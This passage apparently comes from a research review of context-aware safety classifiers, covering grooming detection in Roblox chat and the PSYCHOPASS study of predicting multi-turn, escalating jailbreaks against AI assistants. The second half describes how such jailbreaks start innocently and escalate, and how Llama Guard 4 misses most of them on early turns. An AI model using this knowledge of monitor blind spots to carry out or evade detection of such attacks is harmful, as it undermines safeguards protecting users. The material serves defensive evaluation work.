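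The researchers give an example in which one player says they want to see another, the second asks for an address, and the first then suggests meeting that day. They argue that each message might look harmless on its own, and that the danger lies in where the conversation is heading. They recommend judging a window of messages instead of single ones. Since doing this for every user would take a lot of resources, they suggest applying it mainly to users whose messages the filter has repeatedly blocked.

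The Roblox data are less suited to measuring how often context is needed, because Roblox had already masked many messages that its filter could detect. The harm that remained was therefore more likely to depend on context. Even so, one of the most common categories was profanity in altered spelling, which a reader can usually recognise from one line.

The researchers prompted several open models and chose gpt-oss-120b to search the full collection. On about 2,000 conversations labelled by people, it caught 71% of the unsafe ones with a precision of 32%, which implies that it also flagged about 26% of the safe ones. The researchers chose examples for the prompt after studying the models' errors on the same labelled set, so even these results may be slightly optimistic.

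This is evidence that one prompted model does a mediocre job on 50-line blocks, but Kaushik and Hasan did not run the same model on single messages, which might have worked better or worse. Fixed blocks can also separate a request that starts at line 48 from its answer at line 52, a problem that sliding windows avoid. Up to 48 players can share a server in these games, so a block may mix several conversations.

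A better test would follow the Wikipedia experiment and have two groups of people label the same messages, one seeing each message alone and the other seeing it in its conversation. Running a trained classifier on both versions would then show how much it could use the added context.

### Jailbreaks cut down to their first turns

Some attacks on AI assistants begin innocently and escalate, as grooming does. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) wanted to predict whether such attacks would succeed before they did. They used one language model to attack four models, including a copy of itself. Each attack could last up to eight turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

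Their method turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its content, then treats these lists as points and the conversation as a path through them. Simple classifiers use features of that path, such as its length and sudden changes of direction.

At first these predicted success almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.991, because failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut them all to the first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Length is also a clue in the grooming data, but there the harmful chats are the long ones.

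They then cut the conversations further and compared their classifier with Llama Guard 4:

| Turns read | Path classifier, AUC | Path classifier, recall | Llama Guard 4, AUC | Llama Guard 4, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 72.1% | 0.575 | 24.2% |
| 5 | 0.668 | 63.6% | 0.522 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.648 | 60.3% | 0.494 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.630 | 59.3% | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0.609 | 59.3% | 0.488 | 4.3% |

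Llama Guard's recall was already low with six turns, at 0.242, and fell to 0.043 on short prefixes. The comparison favours the path classifier, because Ozmen and Majumdar retrained their own classifiers for every prefix length, on labels for eventual success, but used Llama Guard unchanged. They did not train Llama Guard on short prefixes or test a path classifier trained on six turns with only two.

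The two monitors also have different purposes. Llama Guard detects harmful content, whereas the test measures how well a monitor predicts which attacks will eventually succeed. Every conversation in the test is an attack, including those labelled negative. The successful attacks in this group took between six and eight turns, so even the first six turns may not contain the harmful answer, and the first two almost certainly don't. There is no obvious reason to expect a content filter to distinguish attacks that will succeed from those that will fail. The published precision implies that, after reading two turns, Llama Guard flagged about 6% of the attacks that would later fail, compared with 4.3% of those that would succeed.

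Because the path classifier was retrained, its results are more informative about prefixes. Its AUC fell from 0.697 with six turns to 0.609 with two because the shorter prefixes contained less of the information it uses, not because the input was unfamiliar. With two turns, it predicted only weakly which attacks would succeed. Of the attacks it flagged, 31% succeeded, compared with 22% of all attacks in the test. The experiment included no ordinary conversations, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate for users who aren't attacking anything.
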